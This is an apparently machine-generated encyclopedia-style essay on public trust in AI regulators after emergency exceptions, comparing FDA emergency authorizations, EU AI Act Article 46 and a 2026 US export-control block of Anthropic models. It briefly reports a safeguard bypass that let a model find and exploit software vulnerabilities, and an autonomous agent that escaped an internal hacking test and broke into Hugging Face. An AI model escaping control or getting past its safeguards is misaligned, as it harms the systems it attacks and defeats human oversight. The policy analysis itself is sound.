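# Public trust in AI safety regulators after emergency exceptions

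## Regulators, public trust and legitimacy

Public trust in a regulator is people's belief that it is competent and honest, follows the rules and acts in the public interest. An AI safety regulator is a public body that tests, approves, restricts or sets binding rules for advanced AI systems. In an emergency, a regulator may make an exception by temporarily setting aside ordinary rules it considers too slow or too weak. It can then allow a product's release after less review than usual, or block a product without the usual process. Most of what researchers know about how these exceptions affect trust comes from medicine, especially from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which allowed the use of unapproved products during the COVID-19 pandemic. A prominent case involving AI occurred in June 2026.

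On 12 June the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials cited national security, gave no specifics in their letter, and seemed to be reacting to a reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor, though it had an interest in seeing it that way.

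The block lasted less than three weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that when it ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had accepted conditions, including a promise to look for and address security risks. Shortly before the general release, officials had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5.

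Suppose the same officials announce next spring that another model is too dangerous to stay online, or approve one early because power companies need it to find holes in their software before an attacker does. People who saw the June order as a prompt response to a real danger would have some reason to believe them, but those who saw it as a whim or a bargaining move would have reason to doubt them, whatever the merits of the new decision.

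### Who oversees frontier models

Few of the bodies that oversee frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can force a developer to do anything.

In the United States the main technical body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. But CAISI is an evaluator rather than a regulator, because nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

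When the United States blocked a model in June, it had no regulator whose job was to decide when to do so. CAISI played only a minor part. Its staff seem to have tested the model days earlier, but the Commerce Department formally made the decision, and Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest for influence among people close to the president. CAISI also played little part when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

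The administration's written policy, by contrast, relies on voluntary cooperation. Ten days before the block, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". The president also disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance for AI models, as the legal blog Alston Privacy notes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the voluntary scheme that the order sets up. National security agencies build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Officials then ask participating developers to give the government those models for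 up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Six AI companies also signed an accord with Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In December the companies agreed to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

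Congress may still create a real regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, which suggests that the practice is far from the voluntary scheme on paper.

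The UK AI Security Institute is also an evaluator, with no direct regulatory powers. By Transformer's count, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Its findings appear in the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models. It seems to have more influence within the UK government than CAISI has within the US government.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving regulators power over AI. Under its 2024 AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order it restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act sets August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. Member states' own authorities supervise AI systems for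 particular uses, such as hiring or credit, and can remove unsafe ones from their national markets.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains the logic of California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, under which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California can compel disclosure because its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives the state no power to stop a release.

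### Why health regulators are the comparison

None of these AI bodies existed in its present form before 2023, so there is little to study. The FDA has a record of more than a century, and pollsters have asked Americans about it many times. Some of those polls came before and some after 2020, when the agency made heavy use of emergency use authorization, which permits the use of an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency. Some of those decisions went badly. *Trust in the Food and Drug Administration* (Feldman, Rand and colleagues, 2024) recalls the criticism that the agency authorized hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma on low-quality data, and the perception that political officials had pressured it. Critics of the June block were also worried about thin evidence and about politicians being close to the decision.

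Evidence from medicine should be a better guide to whether an emergency exception changes people's beliefs about AI regulators than to what they do afterwards. People who distrust the FDA can refuse a vaccine, and the studies that Feldman and colleagues cite link low trust in government officials with lower vaccination rates against H1N1 influenza and COVID-19. People who distrust an AI regulator may stop using a particular chatbot, but they will still encounter the model through an employer or a bank. They express their distrust mainly through politics, in what they ask of legislators and which agencies they are willing to fund.

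### How Feldman and colleagues measured trust

"Do you trust the FDA?" is a poor survey question, because two people can answer no for unrelated reasons. One thinks the agency slow and clumsy, the other thinks it clever and corrupt. Feldman and colleagues got around this by splitting trust into four parts, which they took from earlier work on the reputation of government agencies by Daniel Carpenter, one of the survey's authors, and George Krause. They asked 2,021 Americans in October 2022 how confident they were that the FDA

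- is competent and effective,
- acts in the best interests of the American public,
- abides by the rules and regulations that policy or law sets for it,
- has expertise in health, science and medicine.

Respondents answered each question on a scale from 1 (no confidence) to 4 (the highest confidence). A person's trust score was the mean of the four answers.

The FDA's average score was 2.87, somewhat above the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Expertise scored highest, at 3.06. The other three parts had similar scores, with 2.82 for following the rules, 2.79 for the public interest and 2.78 for competence. Respondents were thus more willing to say that the FDA knows its science than that it does its job well. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the agency's own publications, which are full of trial data, show its expertise more than its other qualities. They add that respondents may simply rate the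 FDA higher on science because they know what it is for.

An emergency exception could greatly change what people believe about a regulator without changing its mean trust score. Suppose a respondent gives the FDA 3 on every part. The agency then skips a step to release a useful drug quickly, and the respondent raises competence to 4 and lowers rule-following to 2. The mean is still 3, and only the separate scores show the change. The four questions also leave out honesty, which is the first thing people will wonder about when a regulator keeps its reasons secret.

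Trust varied widely with political views. Respondents who called themselves extremely liberal averaged 3.20 and conservatives 2.53, more than twice the gap between the FDA's best- and worst-rated qualities. Extremely conservative respondents averaged slightly more than conservatives, at 2.64, but their scores varied more than those of any other political group. Trust was also lower among women, rural residents, people unhappy with their health care, people in worse health, people who paid little attention to health and science news, and people without children under 18. These links held when Feldman and colleagues controlled for the other characteristics. They found no difference by race, Hispanic ethnicity or region, though they warn that the sample had too few Black and Hispanic respondents.

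They asked respondents the same four questions about other institutions. Physicians (3.09) and scientists (2.99) scored above the FDA, while drug companies (2.57), the office of the President (2.29) and Congress (2.10) scored below it. They then estimated how closely trust in each institution was linked to trust in the FDA. In the results below, an odds ratio above 1 means that people who trusted the institution more also tended to trust the FDA more. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no link.

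| Trust in | Odds ratio for higher trust in the FDA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 4.51 | 3.65–5.58 |
| National Institutes of Health | 2.97 | 2.39–3.68 |
| Scientists | 2.00 | 1.65–2.43 |
| Patient advocacy groups | 1.86 | 1.54–2.23 |
| Drug companies | 1.68 | 1.44–1.95 |
| Physicians | 1.32 | 1.10–1.58 |
| Congress | 1.14 | 0.98–1.32 |
| Office of the President | 1.13 | 0.98–1.31 |

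People seem to judge the FDA alongside other health and science institutions, and much less by their view of the politicians in charge. That is mildly good news for a technical AI body under an unpopular president. I would not rely on it heavily, since the intervals for Congress and the President only just include 1 and a weak link may exist. The result for drug companies is harder to interpret. Some people may trust the FDA less because they distrust the industry around it, or some may be trusting by temperament and rate every institution highly.

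The survey has limits that analysis cannot fix. Luminas, a consumer survey firm, drew the respondents from a panel of people who had signed up to answer questions for points exchangeable for gift cards. Quotas matched the sample to the electorate by party, but not by everything else that might affect trust, and just over half the respondents held at least a bachelor's degree. The 81 percent participation rate counts only people who had already clicked on the link. Most importantly, Feldman and colleagues surveyed people once, more than two years after the first pandemic authorizations, so they cannot tell whether anyone's trust rose or fell, or whether an authorization changed it. They also did not ask respondents why they distrusted the agency. The survey is useful here as a way to measure trust and as a snapshot of who trusted the FDA in one week of 2022.

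### Legitimacy, fair procedure and support

A regulator is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide, and in the descriptive sense if people believe it has that right. The sociologist Max Weber used the descriptive sense in *Economy and Society* (1922) to explain why people obey rulers even when fear and self-interest would not be enough. Polls can measure whether people believe a regulator is legitimate, but not whether that belief is correct.

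The June order raises separate legal, moral and public-opinion questions. Courts can decide whether export-control law allowed it. A ruling in the government's favor would not settle the moral question of whether a government ought to be able to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people without stating its reasons. A survey could measure whether Americans think the government had the right, and they might think so even if the lawyers and philosophers all disagreed.

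The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that fair procedure leads people to believe that an authority has the right to decide. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. People who saw these authorities as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law. After a personal encounter with an officer or a judge, their view of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they got what they wanted. Fairness included such things as a chance to state one's case, an honest and neutral decision-maker, polite treatment, and a way to correct mistakes.

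Emergency exceptions threaten procedural fairness because hearings and appeals are the first things a hurried regulator drops. Anthropic's complaint in June was about procedure. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Tyler's finding about fair procedure may not apply to the wider public, however, because the Chicago respondents had dealt with an officer or a judge themselves. In an AI emergency, any hearing would be for the developer, and almost everyone else would only read about it. They may care less about whether the developer was heard than about whether the danger was real.

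In *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), the political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which is satisfaction with what the authorities have lately done, from diffuse support, a "reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will" that lets people put up with decisions they dislike. Specific support can disappear within a week, while diffuse support builds up slowly through upbringing and experience and takes a long run of bad decisions to wear away. Easton also distinguished between support for the people in office, for the system of rules and institutions, and for the political community as a whole.

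Both points apply to regulators. A poll that finds anger the week after an exception may record only dislike of that decision. To find out whether the exception hurt the institution, a pollster has to go back months later and ask about something else the regulator has done. Pollsters also need to separate support for the present regulator from support for oversight, which means approval of having AI regulated at all. Somebody who considers CAISI toothless and the June order arbitrary may want a much stronger regulator as a result.

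Young AI bodies have not had time to build the decades of goodwill that the FDA could draw on in 2020, but this does not necessarily make them fragile. Few people have any opinion of CAISI, so it has little trust to lose. Its first famous decision may create the public's opinion of it rather than change an existing one.

### Two imaginary regulators

A thought experiment shows why the terms need to be kept distinct. A hypothetical country has a Laboratory and a Board. The Laboratory employs the world's best model testers and nearly everyone trusts it, but it has no legal power over developers. The Board has clear legal power to suspend any model, but most people think it is incompetent and too close to the industry. A newly released model starts helping strangers break into hospital networks. The developer would be legally required to switch the model off if the Board ordered it to, but not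 if the Laboratory did.

The Board's order binds the developer whether or not it is popular, while the Laboratory's order is legally only a request. The developer may well comply with the Laboratory anyway, because defying a body that everyone trusts is bad for business, and most people would approve. They might assume that such an expert body must have the power it used, in which case the Laboratory has descriptive legitimacy without the legal right to command.

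On some theories, the Laboratory still has some normative legitimacy. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is justified when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by following their own judgment. By that standard, the Laboratory's skill gives it some claim to be obeyed, and the Board's incompetence weakens the Board's claim whatever the statute provides. I find this persuasive for a single evening but much less so for the years that follow. The Laboratory will sometimes be wrong, and a developer it wrongs has no statute to cite and nowhere to appeal. The public also has no lawful way to replace the Laboratory's directors.

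When newspapers report that the Laboratory had no authority to act, people who trusted it partly for its respect for rules have reason to reconsider, though they may now rate its competence even higher. The Board has authority but lacks public trust. It can take a model offline but cannot make people believe that a model is safe, so hospitals may refuse to use the repaired version even after the Board clears it. A legislature can give the Laboratory authority by passing a law, but it cannot improve the Board's reputation that way. Tyler's research suggests that published reasons and a quick appeal would help the Board's reputation, even among some people who disliked the outcome. A citizen who despises the Board may want new members on it, or a new board, and still want AI to be regulated.

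### Trust that a regulator deserves

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in the 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, that people need to place trust well, which means trusting those who are trustworthy and no one else. A regulator should therefore not necessarily aim for as much trust as it can get, since trusting a careless regulator is a mistake that can get people hurt.

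Feldman and colleagues, writing about the FDA, similarly warn that messages promoting trust in an agency that does not deserve it could backfire, with lasting harm to trust and public health. One of their examples is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved on limited data after breaches of its own protocol. A person who read about those breaches and lost some confidence in the agency's respect for rules was responding sensibly to the evidence.

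A fall in public trust after an emergency exception corrects misplaced trust if the regulator bent its rules on thin evidence or under pressure from politicians, but it is harmful if the regulator acted well and people misread what it did. A poll shows the same drop in either case, so deciding whether the drop is harmful requires first judging the exception itself.

People also need evidence to judge whether a regulator deserves their trust, and American AI oversight in 2026 gives them little. The tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified. The NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, which the Federation of American Scientists criticizes because nobody outside can catch errors. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Some of this secrecy is defensible, since a published test of a model's hacking ability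 could help hackers. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, check the standards before cleared officials make the final decision. This would keep the secret material secret. Without a check of that kind, the public can mostly only guess whether the government's verdict on a model is right.

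## What counts as an emergency exception

Emergency exceptions are all temporary and all respond to an urgent threat, but they differ in five features:

- the trigger, meaning the kind of danger that lets officials depart from the rules
- who decides
- the standard of evidence they have to meet
- the time limit
- the later review, in which someone checks the decision and can reverse it

A legislature can settle all five before any emergency arrives. Outsiders can then check whether officials stayed within the exception, even if they know nothing about the drug or model involved. If officials settle the five during the emergency, outsiders have little to check and mostly have to decide whether to trust the officials. Clear rules do not guarantee good decisions, since a regulator can follow a carefully written emergency law and still release a useless drug, while a minister who improvises can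 be right.

### Exemptions, delays and non-enforcement

Governments also exempt some AI systems from rules for reasons unrelated to emergencies. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This exemption has no end date, and a defense ministry can rely on it without showing a threat or asking permission. The ministry loses it only by using the system for another purpose. If it lends a surveillance system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

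A delayed rule is a different case because it does not yet bind anyone. EU lawmakers did not have to cite an urgent threat when they agreed in 2026 to postpone the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explain that technical standards and national assessment bodies were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

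Sometimes a government does not enforce a rule that is still in effect. For most of 2025, the US government did not enforce a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though the Supreme Court had upheld the law. President Trump extended the pause several times by executive order. Companies that kept distributing the app had only the government's assurance that nobody would prosecute them later.

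An emergency exception can become permanent if officials keep renewing it. The main US export-control statute lapsed in 2001. Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year until Congress passed a new statute in 2018, by which time few people would have described export licensing as an emergency measure.

### Relaxing and restricting exceptions

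A relaxing exception lets a product out early, and a restricting exception blocks or withdraws one. Which kind a regulator makes depends largely on whether its ordinary rules require approval before release. American law forbids the sale of a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the agency's emergency exceptions are mostly relaxing. A developer in the United States can release a frontier model without anyone's approval, so emergency measures for these models will mostly be restricting. Most of the evidence from health regulators therefore concerns people's reactions to relaxing exceptions, while the best-known AI case so far is a restricting one.

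Patients can refuse an emergency drug they distrust, but customers who thought the government was wrong about Fable 5 in June could not keep using it. If a model were released hastily, refusing to use it would not protect people from someone else using it to hack a hospital.

Relaxing exceptions can weaken the evidence that ordinary review depends on. In the late 1980s, AIDS patients wanted an unapproved drug called ddI, and Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, proposed a "parallel track" that would supply it to them while clinical trials continued. Some health officials objected that patients who could get the drug anyway would have no reason to volunteer for a trial, according to *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, a short history from the Food and Drug Law Institute. The FDA adopted the proposal with President George H. W. Bush's support.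 A restricting exception also prevents evidence from being gathered, because once a model is offline nobody finds out whether the feared attack would have happened.

### How an emergency use authorization works

Congress gave the FDA the power to issue emergency use authorizations (EUAs) in the Project BioShield Act of 2004, mainly out of concern about bioterrorism after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The agency used the power sparingly at first. FDLI counts 22 EUAs during the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 and well over 400 in about the first year and a half of COVID-19.

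Under Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, political appointees start the emergency authorization procedure. The secretary of homeland security, defense, or health and human services (HHS) determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The HHS secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a type of product. This declaration does not itself let any particular product onto the market. HHS Secretary Alex Azar made such a declaration for COVID-19 tests in February 2020 and later for other products.

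The FDA can then authorize an individual product if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and if no adequate approved alternative is available.

Full approval of a drug requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. Congress adopted that standard in 1962, after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere. Suppose a new drug stops a virus in a test tube, and 30 of 40 patients who took it recovered. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many would have recovered anyway, so the evidence falls far short of substantial. In a declared emergency, the same evidence might still make it reasonable to believe that the drug may be effective.

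The EUA standard is a minimum, and the FDA can ask for more. It did so for the COVID-19 vaccines, which would go to healthy people. Under an approach called "EUA plus", it expected large trials in which at least half the participants had been followed for two months after their last dose. Hydroxychloroquine received an EUA on far weaker evidence. Both carried the label "authorized for emergency use", so a person who read only the label could not have told how different the evidence was.

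In the spring of 2020, the FDA extended the power further because tests were scarce, issuing "umbrella" EUAs for whole categories of diagnostic and antibody tests. Tests in these categories reached the market before the agency had evaluated each one. The FDA ended that policy on 21 July and went back to reviewing antibody tests case by case. FDLI describes the policy as a judgment that unreliable tests were a smaller risk than having no testing data at all.

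An authorization comes with conditions. As far as practicable, the FDA must ensure that patients know the product has only emergency authorization, what its known risks and benefits are, and that they may refuse it. Manufacturers must monitor and report side effects. The agency can also limit who receives the product, as when it authorized hydroxychloroquine only for certain hospitalized patients who could not join a clinical trial.

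The FDA must periodically review its emergency use authorizations (EUAs) and can revise or revoke one when the criteria no longer hold. It authorized hydroxychloroquine on 28 March 2020 and revoked the authorization on 15 June. An EUA also ends when the HHS secretary terminates the declaration behind it. Declarations originally expired after a year unless the secretary renewed them, but Congress removed that limit in 2013, and they now have no fixed end date. The declarations that supported COVID-19 EUAs were legally separate from the federal public health emergency and stayed in force after it ended in May 2023.

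Outside review of emergency use authorizations is weak. The FDA has to publish and explain them, but section 564 commits the decisions to "agency discretion". That makes them very hard to challenge in court, so the main check on a bad authorization is the FDA itself.

The European Union used a conditional marketing authorization for the same vaccines. The European Medicines Agency recommends one when a medicine's benefits appear to outweigh its risks, the company can probably supply the missing data later, the medicine meets an unmet need, and the benefit of having it now outweighs the risk of deciding on incomplete data. The authorization lasts a year and can be renewed, but the company must complete specified studies to keep it. The medicine is fully licensed in the meantime, while a product under an EUA remains legally unapproved. American opponents of vaccine mandates used that unapproved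 status in their arguments.

Europe also grants conditional authorizations when there is no emergency, often for cancer drugs. The procedure is an ordinary rule for promising medicines, so a regulator that uses it in a pandemic does not have to tell the public that it has set its normal rules aside. Experiments could test whether that distinction changes how people feel about a vaccine.

### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

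The closest counterpart to an EUA in AI law is *Article 46* of the EU AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system normally has to complete a conformity assessment before selling it, to check that it meets the Act's requirements for things such as data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority, which polices products on the market, can allow the system to be used while the assessment is under way.

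The authority needs a justified request and exceptional reasons. These can be public security or the protection of people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission covers only that country and lasts for a limited period, though the article sets no maximum. The provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

Article 46 relaxes less than it seems to, because the authority can give permission only if it concludes that the system already meets the Act's requirements. It postpones the procedure for proving this but doesn't lower the standard of evidence, as an EUA does. For most kinds of high-risk system, that procedure is the provider's own internal check, with no outside inspector, so the exception would mainly let providers postpone their own paperwork.

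Suppose an earthquake has cut off a region, and dispatchers want to start using a small company's software that night to rank emergency calls by urgency. The Act treats this use as high-risk. The authority can allow it, but must first conclude that the software is accurate, well documented and open to human control. If the authority has seen the software before, it may have grounds to conclude this. Otherwise it will have to refuse or base its conclusion on the company's word alone.

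Law-enforcement and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission in a justified case of urgency, for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission during the use or soon afterward. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. Deleting the rankings would not undo the dispatchers' earlier decisions about where to send ambulances.

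The national authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about each permission, though it need not share sensitive operational data from police work. They have 15 calendar days to object, and if nobody does, the permission counts as justified. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the permission breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country concerned and hears from the companies involved before it decides. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it. Anthropic had to act in June without a comparable hearing.

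Article 46 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed that May moved the requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software, to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 46 has almost no effect, because providers of these systems do not need a conformity assessment that an authority could postpone. No use of Article 46 is publicly known. It will never cover AI built into products such as toys and lifts, because the emergency provisions of those products' own safety laws apply instead.

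Article 46 also does not apply to frontier models themselves, because a general-purpose model needs no conformity assessment before its release in the EU. A high-risk product built on the model does need one. A European official who wanted to release a new model quickly so that power companies could find security flaws in their software would not need Article 46 unless the product built on it was high-risk.

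### The US government's interventions in 2026

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI in front of technology executives on 21 May 2026. He canceled the event and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. He reportedly did so after calls from former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The order he signed on 2 June included a 30-day review, which was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

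That order made voluntary review, without licensing, the ordinary policy. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned its clients that if most large developers took part, those that stayed out could face informal pressure, and voluntary review could gradually become an expected standard of care. Developers might also be unable to tell beforehand whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", since the criteria are classified and not open to public comment.

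Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different legal power, export controls. These cover goods that leave the country and also "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and applied even to the company's foreign employees. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it suspended everyone's access because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

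Amazon researchers reported a bypass that let the model identify software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. Anthropic said that the government described its evidence only verbally, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would keep nearly all new frontier models off the market. Whether the company is right depends on what else the government knew.

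Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches users or uses the government has not allowed. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* adds that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Those safeguards may have lowered the risk, but this does not show that the original risk was large enough to justify cutting off every user.

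The government's declared policy for releasing frontier models was voluntary review, and it departed from that policy for 18 days because of what it regarded as an urgent threat. This fits the definition of a restricting exception. The administration could reasonably object on legal grounds that it made no exception, because export control is an established power and the secretary used it, but the definition applies whether or not the departure was lawful.

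OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. DW reported that the government only asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners, and that the company complied. Any company may agree to wait, so a request does not break a rule. But a developer that has watched the Commerce Department cut off a competitor's best model will think hard before refusing one. Informal requests also give the public less to examine than orders do, because there may be no document stating a reason or an end date.

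The administration's unpublished testing framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. This exemption for a whole category of models is not an emergency exception, because it neither depends on a threat nor expires. It is also an odd choice on safety grounds, since open-weight models are the only kind a government cannot recall after release.

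### Proposals for emergency shutdown powers

Lawmakers have since proposed putting powers to restrict AI into law before the next emergency. The immediate cause was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was an autonomous agent, built on OpenAI's models, that had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

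The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow or stop them. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Roll Call reports that emergencies would include losing control of a system, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

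The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and that covered systems are those offered to third parties. Training must also have cost over $100 million in computing, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A very dangerous model would therefore fall outside the bill on its first day on sale, unless the final rules treat it differently.

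In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January.

California's proposal has a narrower trigger. The state could order an emergency shutdown if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it, according to *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026). In a case like that of Fable 5, officials would first have to ask whether the developer could fix the problem itself. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024 and revived the idea in an executive order in September 2026. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November.

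According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), the governor's office calls this a "kill switch", but the report describes several layers of intervention. Developers would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. These deadlines matter for a shutdown power because most of the harm may already be done if officials learn of an incident two weeks late. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

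None of this was law in early December. Four legislators had drafted bills, and Newsom planned an executive order so that state agencies could prepare for them, according to Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*. Newsom wanted a special session, in which new laws could take effect immediately, but the decision will more likely fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law". Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding certain obligations for AI developers. In November, one of its sponsors outlined a version that would leave more protective state laws in place, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed.

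### How the exceptions compare

The table below scores how well an outsider could use published rules to check each feature of three exceptions. "Clear" means the rules settle the feature in advance, "partial" means they settle some of it, and "none" means officials left it open. The scores rate the design of the exceptions, not the decisions officials made under them.

| Feature | EUA | Article 46 | June export controls |
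|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Clear: a declared emergency or the potential for one | Clear: four listed grounds | Partial: national security, without specifics |
| Who decides | Clear: the HHS secretary declares, the FDA authorizes | Clear: a national authority, which the Commission can overrule | Partial: formally the Commerce Department |
| Standard of evidence | Clear but low: "may be effective", with benefits above risks | Clear and high: the system meets the Act's requirements | None |
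| Time limit | Partial: until revocation or the end of the declaration | Partial: while the assessment continues | None |
| Later review | Partial: mainly by the FDA itself | Clear: 15 days for objections, then the Commission | Partial: by the Commerce Department itself |

Article 46 scores best, but no authority has had to apply it under pressure. The EUA scores lower but has been used in a pandemic. The June controls score worst, yet they lasted only 18 days, while some EUAs continued for years. The lack of a time limit matters most to people who don't know at the start how long a measure will last, such as Anthropic and its customers, who could not know in mid-June whether the models would return within a week or at all.

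Review in June was also weak because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the public comment procedures and lawsuits that other agencies face. A company can still challenge an order as unconstitutional, but it cannot easily ask a judge whether the evidence was good enough.

### Three theories of legitimate exceptions

Officials may have no right to make an exception even if its five features are clear. Legal scholars disagree about what gives officials that right, and they have debated it mostly in connection with terrorism and war.

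In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposes that emergency powers should depend on repeated consent from the legislature. The executive may act alone for a week or two, after which the emergency ends unless a majority of the legislature votes to continue it for about two months. The next extension takes 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and any later one 80 percent. A government facing a real emergency should be able to persuade most of its opponents, and if it cannot, its special powers expire automatically.

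American law instead puts the burden on those who want to end an emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency continues as long as the president renews it each year. Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto the resolution. Presidents renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Under Ackerman's scheme, the June controls would have needed a vote in Congress by about 26 June. That vote would at least have forced officials to explain their evidence to legislators, in closed session if necessary. But legislators may vote with their party whatever the evidence, and then meeting the rising threshold would depend more on the size of the opposition than on how serious the danger is.

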